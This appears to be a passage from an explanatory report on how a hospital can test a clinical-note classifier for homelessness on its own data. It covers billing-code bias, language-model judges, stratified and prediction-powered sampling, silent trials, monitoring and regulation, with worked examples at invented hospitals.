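Coding also varies between hospitals. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* (Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 10,334 charts from ten German hospitals. The sensitivity of sepsis codes ranged from 10.7% to 58.5% across hospitals. Counting any patient with codes for both an infection and organ failure raised the overall sensitivity for severe sepsis from 34% to 73%, but lowered the PPV from 83% to 35%.

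If homelessness codes varied as much, they could make the same classifier look much more accurate at one hospital than at another. At the invented target hospital, 900 of the classifier's 3,350 flags are correct, so its true PPV is 0.27. Assume that codes are never wrong when present and are missing at random. With 10.7% of cases coded, only 96 flags would match a code, and the apparent PPV would be 0.03. With 58.5% coded, it would be 0.16.

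Sensitivity measured against the codes would be correct in this example, but only because the codes were missing at random. Schwarzkopf and colleagues found that sepsis often went uncoded when doctors had not named it in the chart. A text classifier is likely to miss those same patients. If coders recorded homelessness only when a note stated it in plain words, the invented classifier's sensitivity would be 0.975 against the codes but 0.90 against chart review.

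Testing against billing codes is most misleading when developers also trained the classifier on codes, because it learns which notes lead to a code rather than which patients have the condition. A classifier that reproduced the Chicago codes perfectly would score 100% against them but miss nearly three quarters of the patients with unstable housing. Classifiers that take codes as input, like the Boston heart failure classifier, have a milder form of this problem.

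### Prescriptions, laboratory values and addresses

A laboratory result does not depend on how a doctor words a note, so its errors are more likely to be independent of a text classifier's. But only patients whose doctors ordered the test have a result, and some labels, such as homelessness, have no laboratory test. Prescriptions are less specific. Furosemide, a common heart failure drug, also treats fluid retention in kidney and liver disease, and some patients with mild heart failure do not take it.

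For homelessness, the nearest equivalent is the patient's recorded address. *Change in address in electronic health records* describes a rule that combined a homelessness code with addresses such as "undomiciled", a shared living facility or the hospital itself. Reviewers read the charts of ten patients who met the rule and found documented homelessness in only five. The other five met it because the hospital's address was on file as their home, so the team dropped that criterion. Registration staff at another hospital may record addresses differently, and a reviewer would find this out only by reading charts there.

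### Language models as annotators

A stronger language model can read every note and apply a written definition, which billing codes cannot do. Researchers often call a model used this way a judge. Several recent studies compared language models' labels with chart review, and on some tasks the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models* (2025), Pak, Kanjilal and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to list symptoms in admission notes from five hospitals in one Boston system. On 303 notes, its kappa with a physician was 0.69, compared with 0.73 between two physicians on a subset of 100. The model outperformed diagnosis codes on every measure. It found 70% of the symptoms the physician had listed. Its accuracy of 99.3% is inflated because nearly all of the 404 possible symptoms were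 absent from any given note.

*Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* reports a similar result for GPT-5.2 on 100 neurology notes. The model agreed with each of two annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but less well on features that were rare, ambiguous or inconsistently recorded. Matching human agreement is a limited achievement when the humans often disagree, and the model may still make different kinds of mistakes than they do.

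Results from separate institutions are less encouraging. In *irAE-GPT*, Bejan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, now an old model, to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy in records from Vanderbilt, the University of California, San Francisco, and trials by the drug company Roche. The review *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* reports that F1 ranged from 0.56 to 0.66 and sensitivity from 0.74 to 0.88, and that the model tended to report side effects that reviewers had not found. A second review, *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, cites another study in which a language model had about 95% sensitivity and 94% specificity but a PPV of only 15%. These figures imply that about 1% of the encounters were true cases.

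Language models can miss information as well as raise false alarms. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, a study of breast cancer records from several institutions, surgical details were missing for 12.2% of patients with multiple operations when a language model extracted them, and for 3.1% when physicians did. The model usually recorded only one of the operations. A judge with this weakness might classify one note about a patient's housing correctly but still misclassify a patient who had moved in and out of shelters over several years.

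The difficulty also varies by condition. In Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison of 46 models on notes from the NIH and Boston, the GPT and Claude models had an average F1 of about 0.93 for high blood pressure but 0.77 for drug abuse, which only nine patients had. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better on both.

### The judge's accuracy also comes from somewhere else

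Researchers measured each of these agreement figures on particular notes and against particular reviewers. A hospital that relies on a published figure for the judge is assuming that accuracy measured elsewhere will hold on its own notes, which it was unwilling to assume about the classifier.

Suppose a judge has a published sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.99 for homelessness, and it labels 2.9% of the target hospital's notes as cases. The prevalence correction gives an estimate of 2.0%. If the judge's specificity at the target hospital were 0.98, the same labels would imply a prevalence of about 0.9%, and if it were 0.995, about 2.5%. Small errors would also make the judge's labels unreliable for measuring sensitivity, as they did with chart reviewers' labels.

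*Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication* used GPT-4 to label 25,000 patient records, 360 of which it classified as rheumatoid arthritis. Against those labels, an existing algorithm had a sensitivity of 93.0% (95% interval 89.9% to 95.5%). This estimate looks more precise than it is because the interval doesn't account for GPT-4's labelling errors. If GPT-4 had wrongly labelled 0.5% of the patients without the disease, about 120 of the 360 cases would be false.

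Accuracy can also fall when a system moves from a research dataset to daily use. The language model system in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* had an F1 of 0.92 on past notes, but 0.72 to 0.79 during three months of silent use, running in the background without affecting care. The two figures may have been calculated slightly differently, and F1 could have fallen simply because side effects were rarer during silent use. *Social Determinants of Health Extraction From Clinical Notes Across Institutions* (Keloth, Selek and Chen, 2025) reports an F1 above 0.9 for a language model trained and tested on the same social-factor dataset, but found that problems remained when models moved between datasets.

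The judge's errors may also overlap with the classifier's. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, especially if the same company had made them, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models, sometimes marking their correct answers as wrong. A hospital should therefore choose a judge that is clearly stronger than the classifier and, if possible, from a different developer.

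Labels that human reviewers make with the judge's help are not independent of it. In a separate experiment in the study of silent use, trial staff were shown the system's suggestions. Agreement between them rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their labels also became more accurate, but part of the extra agreement may have come from seeing the same suggestions.

A judge has information that the source labels lack, such as the meaning of "undomiciled" and the definition in the hospital's prompt. But it would give the same labels to the identical notes at North and South, although their true labels differ. A hospital needs people to label some of its notes to learn how often the judge is wrong on them, and it can use even a small labeled sample to correct the judge's labels for the rest.

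## How should a hospital test the classifier on its own notes?

The most direct way to measure the classifier's accuracy at the target hospital is to have reviewers label some of the hospital's notes. Labelling is slow, so the choice of notes matters. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, trial staff working without AI took a median of seven minutes per note to record six side effects in detail. Homelessness is simpler to record, but labelling all 50,000 notes at the invented target hospital would still take about 1,700 hours at two minutes per note.

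### What 200 random notes show

At a prevalence of 2%, 200 random notes contain about four cases and 13 flagged notes. If the classifier catches all four cases, the exact 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 0.40 to 1. The PPV, measured on 13 flagged notes, is uncertain by about 0.24 in each direction. The sample also has a 9% chance of containing at most one case. To get 200 cases, the number the source hospital had, reviewers would have to label about 10,000 random notes.

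The same 200 notes, the most that STEAM replaced in its simulations, are enough to estimate accuracy to within 0.03. But when the condition is this rare, missed cases barely lower accuracy.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged notes separately

The hospital already knows which notes the classifier flagged, so it can draw separate random samples of flagged and unflagged notes. If reviewers label 200 of the 3,350 flagged notes and find 54 cases, the PPV is 0.27, with a 95% interval of about 0.21 to 0.33. A simple random sample of all notes would need about 3,000 notes to include 200 flagged ones.

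The unflagged notes limit how many cases the classifier could have missed. If reviewers label n of them and find no cases, the upper 95% limit on the share that are cases is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 800 notes this is about 0.37%, or 174 missed cases among the 46,650 unflagged notes. With a PPV of 0.27, about 900 flags are correct, so sensitivity is at least 900 / (900 + 174) = 0.84.

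Reviewers may well find a missed case even if the classifier is good. The last column of the table shows how likely each result is if the true sensitivity is 0.90.

| Missed cases found in 800 unflagged notes | Upper 95% limit | Sensitivity is at least | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37% | 0.84 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.59% | 0.77 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.79% | 0.71 | 26% |

These limits assume that the PPV is known exactly. If it is also estimated from a sample of 200 flags, the lower limit for sensitivity when no missed cases are found drops to about 0.76. The limits are also too optimistic if many notes concern the same few patients.

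To combine the two samples, the analyst weights each by its group's share of all notes. Let W₁ and W₀ be the shares of notes that are flagged and unflagged (0.067 and 0.933), and p₁ and p₀ the shares of cases that reviewers find in the two samples. Then:

prevalence = W₁p₁ + W₀p₀

sensitivity = W₁p₁ / (W₁p₁ + W₀p₀)

accuracy = W₁p₁ + W₀(1 − p₀)

Suppose the classifier flags 6.7% of notes, and reviewers find 54 cases in a sample of 200 flagged notes and 2 in a sample of 800 unflagged ones. Weighting each group by its share of all notes gives an estimated prevalence of 0.067 × 0.27 + 0.933 × 0.0025 = 2.0% and a sensitivity of 0.89. Counting all 1,000 labels equally would give a prevalence of 5.6% and a sensitivity of 54 / 56 = 0.96, both too high.

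With n₁ flagged and n₀ unflagged notes in the samples, the 95% interval for prevalence is the estimate plus or minus:

1.96 × √(W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₀²p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀)

In this example the margin is 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 notes drawn at random. The same margin applies to accuracy. Separate sampling barely narrows the margin for sensitivity, because a random sample of 1,000 notes would already include about 933 unflagged ones.

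Reviewers who wrongly label 1% of non-cases as cases will find about eight false "missed cases" in the 800 unflagged notes. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss, without knowing what the classifier decided.

### Looking where missed cases are likely

Most unflagged notes do not mention housing, so reviewers could concentrate on those that do. A keyword search may be enough to find them. In the study of immune-related side effects, searching for a list of 779 terms detected the side effects about as well as some of the language model methods.

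Suppose a search finds 2,000 unflagged notes that mention housing. Reviewers label 400 of these and 400 of the other 44,650 unflagged notes, and find 16 cases in the first group and none in the second. The hospital must weight each label by the inverse of its note's chance of being chosen. A housing note had a one-in-five chance, so each case found counts as five, which gives an estimate of 80 missed cases and a sensitivity of 0.92. Without the weights, 16 cases in 800 notes would give an estimate of 933 missed cases and a sensitivity of 0.49.

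The second group still limits what the hospital can conclude. One case found there would represent 112 cases in the estimate and lower the estimated sensitivity to 0.82. Even if reviewers find none in 400 notes, up to 333 cases could remain in that group. Finding no cases in 800 random unflagged notes would give a stronger guarantee. Targeted sampling works well for finding examples of errors, but reviewers also have to read many ordinary-looking notes to rule out a large number of missed cases.

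The hospital can also change how it selects notes as labels come in. If most missed cases in the first batch mention relatives, the next batch can include more such notes. The analyst has to record each note's chance of selection before anyone labels it, and every note must have some chance, because weighting cannot correct for notes that reviewers could never have seen.

### Prediction-powered inference

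The best configuration in the side-effect study cost about two US cents per note, so a language model could label all 50,000 notes for about $1,000. Prediction-powered inference uses a small random sample of human labels to correct the model's average:

corrected average = model's average over all notes + average of (human label − model label) over the sample

Suppose the model labels 2.9% of all notes as cases. In a random sample of 1,000 notes, it labels 33 as cases and reviewers label 24. The model's rate is 0.9 points too high in the sample, so the corrected prevalence is 2.9% − 0.9% = 2.0%. The reviewers' labels alone would give 2.4%. The corrected estimate is lower because the sample happened to contain a larger share of notes that the model labels as cases (3.3%) than the hospital's notes as a whole (2.9%).

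The correction removes the model's bias on average, even if the model is poor, because reviewers measure its errors on the hospital's own notes. The reviewed notes need to be a random sample, or have known chances of selection, and labels from the source hospital can't replace them. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the "difference estimator".

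A newer version multiplies the model's labels by a weight, λ:

corrected average = human average in the sample + λ × (model's average over all notes − model's average in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with the best weight and many unlabelled notes, the method reduces the number of human labels needed by a share of about R², the squared correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. For a yes-or-no label with prevalence p, where the model labels a share f of notes as cases:

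R² = p × (sensitivity − f)² / [(1 − p) × f × (1 − f)]

The table applies this rule to the invented hospitals. The judge is the earlier language model with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, and its errors are independent of the classifier's.

| What the hospital estimates | Cheap labels | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, when it is 20% | Classifier's flags | 67% |
| Prevalence, when it is 2% | Classifier's flags | 23% |
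| Prevalence, when it is 2% | Judge's labels | 62% |
| Classifier's accuracy at 2% prevalence | Judge's labels | 81% |
| Share of unflagged notes that are cases | Judge's labels | 16% |

The last row matters most to a hospital worried about missed cases. Among the unflagged notes, the judge would find 95 of the 100 missed cases but also wrongly mark about 466 other notes, so the hospital could learn little from its labels about the exact number missed. If the judge overlooked the same notes as the classifier, it would help even less.

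With the wrong weight, the method can give a wider interval than the human labels alone. For example, using the classifier's flags with a weight of 1 to estimate a prevalence of 2% would make the interval about 1.6 times as wide. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a simulation in which a poor predictor widened the interval by 6% and an ideal one narrowed it by 61%.

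The analyst usually must estimate the best weight from the same small sample, which adds error. For data that follow a bell curve, Mani and colleagues calculate that the method helps only if the correlation between model and human labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200. Yes-or-no labels have no threshold this simple, and a sample with four cases gives a poor estimate of the correlation however many non-cases it contains.

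Using the same labels to fit the predictor and to make the correction can also make intervals too narrow. In the same simulation, when analysts used the same 200 labels for both steps, the 95% intervals contained the right answer only 87% of the time. Fitting the predictor on one part of the labels and correcting on another raised this to 94%.

### Fixing the pass mark in advance

Before testing the classifier, a hospital should write down the measure it will use, the minimum value it will accept and the sample size, and check that a good classifier would be likely to pass. If it decides what counts as good enough after seeing the results, it can justify accepting almost any classifier.

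Suppose the hospital requires 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 0.80. As calculated earlier, a sensitivity of 0.80 or higher means at most 225 missed cases, or 0.48% of the unflagged notes. If reviewers read a sample of 800 unflagged notes, the classifier passes only if they find no missed cases. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 0.90 would fail this test 82% of the time. With a sample of 3,000, the hospital could allow up to eight missed cases in the sample, and the same classifier would pass about 80% of the time. Reviewing the larger sample would take about 100 hours at two minutes per note.

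A hospital that can't do this could set a lower pass mark or use a prior estimate of sensitivity from similar hospitals. It should not keep labelling more notes until the classifier passes, because each new test gives a bad classifier another chance to pass by luck.

### Running the classifier without acting on it

To test whether the classifier works in daily use, a hospital needs more than a labelled sample of old notes. It can run a silent trial, in which the classifier processes new notes as they arrive but staff do not see its output. Reviewers later label a sample of these notes and compare their labels with the output. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes such a trial for a sepsis warning system in two emergency departments in San Diego. One reason for the trial was that notes may be missing or incomplete when the system has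 to make a prediction. For example, a classifier that identifies homeless patients from finished notes might miss one in daily use because the social worker's note arrives a day later.

The side-effect study's silent trial covered 884 notes. The system's output matched human review for the severity of every side effect, past and current, in 62% of notes. This was lower than in the study's earlier results, even though the trial took place in the same health system. The researchers attribute the drop partly to newer note templates and a wider range of patients.

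A silent trial also shows how much work the flags will create. If the invented hospital's 50,000 notes cover three months, social workers would get about 37 flags a day, of which 10 would be correct. The hospital can check whether it has enough staff to handle the flags before anyone depends on the system.

Silent trials vary widely in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUC and PPV, but far fewer reported checking the outputs against what was clinically true at the site. There are no formal guidelines for running these trials. Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote the review, wants them to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

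### Checking groups of patients

A classifier can perform well overall but miss many cases in one group. Suppose 10% of the invented hospital's patients need an interpreter, and the classifier correctly flags 90 cases in their notes. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged notes would include about 300 from this group. If reviewers found no missed cases in those 300, there could still be up to 46 in the group's other unflagged notes, so the classifier might be missing a third of the group's homeless patients.

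The hospital can sample more heavily from groups where it expects trouble and reweight the labels afterwards. It should choose the groups in advance and keep the list short. If it tests ten groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% when the tests are independent. A stricter threshold for each test reduces false alarms but also makes a real problem harder to detect.

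### Monitoring after launch

The hospital can monitor the flag rate without labeling any notes. At about 3,850 notes a week, chance alone would usually keep the invented hospital's weekly rate within 0.8 points of 6.7%, so a jump to 8% would be worth investigating. But accuracy can change while the flag rate stays steady, as the "undomiciled" example showed, so reviewers also need to label some flagged and unflagged notes regularly. The unflagged notes are easy to neglect, because social workers following up on flags will discover false alarms but not missed cases.

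*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* argues that monitoring is usually too occasional and informal, and that hospitals should replace it with statistical tests whose error rates are known. It cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after launch. The proposal has two stages. The first tests whether the data have changed, and the second tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance, τ, that the hospital sets in advance:

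no alarm: performance before − performance now ≤ τ

alarm: performance before − performance now > τ

Suppose the invented hospital measures its PPV on 200 flagged notes at launch and on 200 more each quarter, with a tolerance of 0.05. If the PPV was 0.27 at launch, it would have to fall to about 0.15 before a test with a 5% false alarm rate detected a drop larger than the tolerance. The test would often miss a smaller but real drop. Setting the tolerance in advance makes this weakness visible, but the hospital can reduce it only by labeling more notes.

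The first stage would miss a new definition of homelessness, so reviewers should label some notes even if the notes haven't changed. The paper acknowledges that scarce labels are an unsolved problem at every stage.

Some changes should prompt a new test immediately. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering revalidation whenever the model, prompt or another part of the system changes. If a hospital uses a prompted model through an outside company, the company's updates count as such changes. New record software, a new AI scribe or a new definition of the label is an equally good reason to retest. The hospital also needs a rule for switching the classifier off. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system when its performance falls outside limits set in advance.

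### What accreditors, regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

In the United States, the most specific requests to hospitals come from the Joint Commission, the main hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes clinicians and companies. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025, recommends that hospitals:

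- ask vendors how they tested a tool, and whether they will validate it on a sample that represents the place of use
- test tools on local data, including for bias
- monitor tools after launch, and more often if they influence clinical decisions.

The guidance gives no sample sizes or pass marks, so a hospital could follow it by labelling 200 random notes and still learn almost nothing about missed cases.

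In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on the guidance (Digital Health Insights, 2026). It covers how a hospital manages AI and does not validate individual tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A certified hospital may therefore still be using an inaccurate classifier.

The FDA's rules apply mainly to manufacturers. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency said manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring a device's performance after it goes on sale, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. The FDA has since put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda. In September 2025 it also asked for comments on how to measure performance in real use, stating that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks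 do not predict it effectively. Some companies replied that existing quality controls should cover the monitoring, RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports.

Many text classifiers may get little FDA oversight. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes the agency as relaxing its oversight of tools whose output clinicians can review for themselves. A social worker can easily check a homelessness flag against the note, but nobody reviews the notes the classifier leaves unflagged.

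Reporting guidelines for researchers include TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for studies of prediction models, and TRIPOD-LLM, which extends it to large language models. According to *TRIAGE*, the TRIPOD guidance for AI and STARD-AI, a similar guideline for diagnostic tests, require researchers to explain clearly where their data came from, how they validated the model, and under what conditions their accuracy claims apply. These details would help a target hospital judge how similar the source was. But a completely reported classifier can still fail at another hospital, and no checklist requires a hospital to test one.

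### One outside test or a test at every hospital?

Critics argue that a successful test at a second hospital shows only that the model worked at that hospital at that time, though developers have traditionally treated it as proof that the model works elsewhere. *From bedside to bench* argues that no tool can ever be considered fully validated and that validation must be repeated as populations and care change. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* describes growing calls for a test at every site before launch, with further checks afterwards.

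The main objection to local testing is its cost. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, note that nearly two thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds and that many of them lack the staff and money for it. They cite research in which 61% of hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy locally, but only 44% had checked for bias on their own data. They also question whether thousands of hospitals should repeat the same work. Hospitals can rely on state licensing instead of assessing every doctor's competence from scratch, but no equivalent agency exists for AI. CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories to test tools on hospitals' behalf. The Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics fear that an industry-heavy group could entrench the largest vendors.

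Small hospitals are also at a statistical disadvantage. A hospital might have a tenth as many notes as the invented target, but the same prevalence and accuracy. If its reviewers found no missed cases in 800 unflagged notes, it could conclude that sensitivity was at least 0.86, almost the same guarantee as the larger hospital gets. The review would take almost the same amount of work but benefit a tenth as many patients.

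A central laboratory could remove some of this burden by running a classifier at 20 hospitals, publishing the full counts and annotation guidelines, and showing how widely sensitivity varies. A classifier that failed at several of them would not be worth testing locally. But the laboratory could not know a new hospital's prevalence, its definition of homelessness or the names of its local shelters. Small hospitals with the same record software and definitions could also pool their labels, as long as they checked each site's results separately, since an average could hide one hospital's failure.

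How much local testing a hospital needs also depends on what it will do with the flags. If social workers will use them only to find extra patients, and staff keep asking every patient about housing, a missed case leaves that patient no worse off. Labelling 200 flagged notes, about seven hours' work, would then show whether the flags are worth following up. If the hospital plans to stop asking patients and rely on the classifier, any patient the classifier misses could get no help, so the hospital has to test the unflagged notes too.
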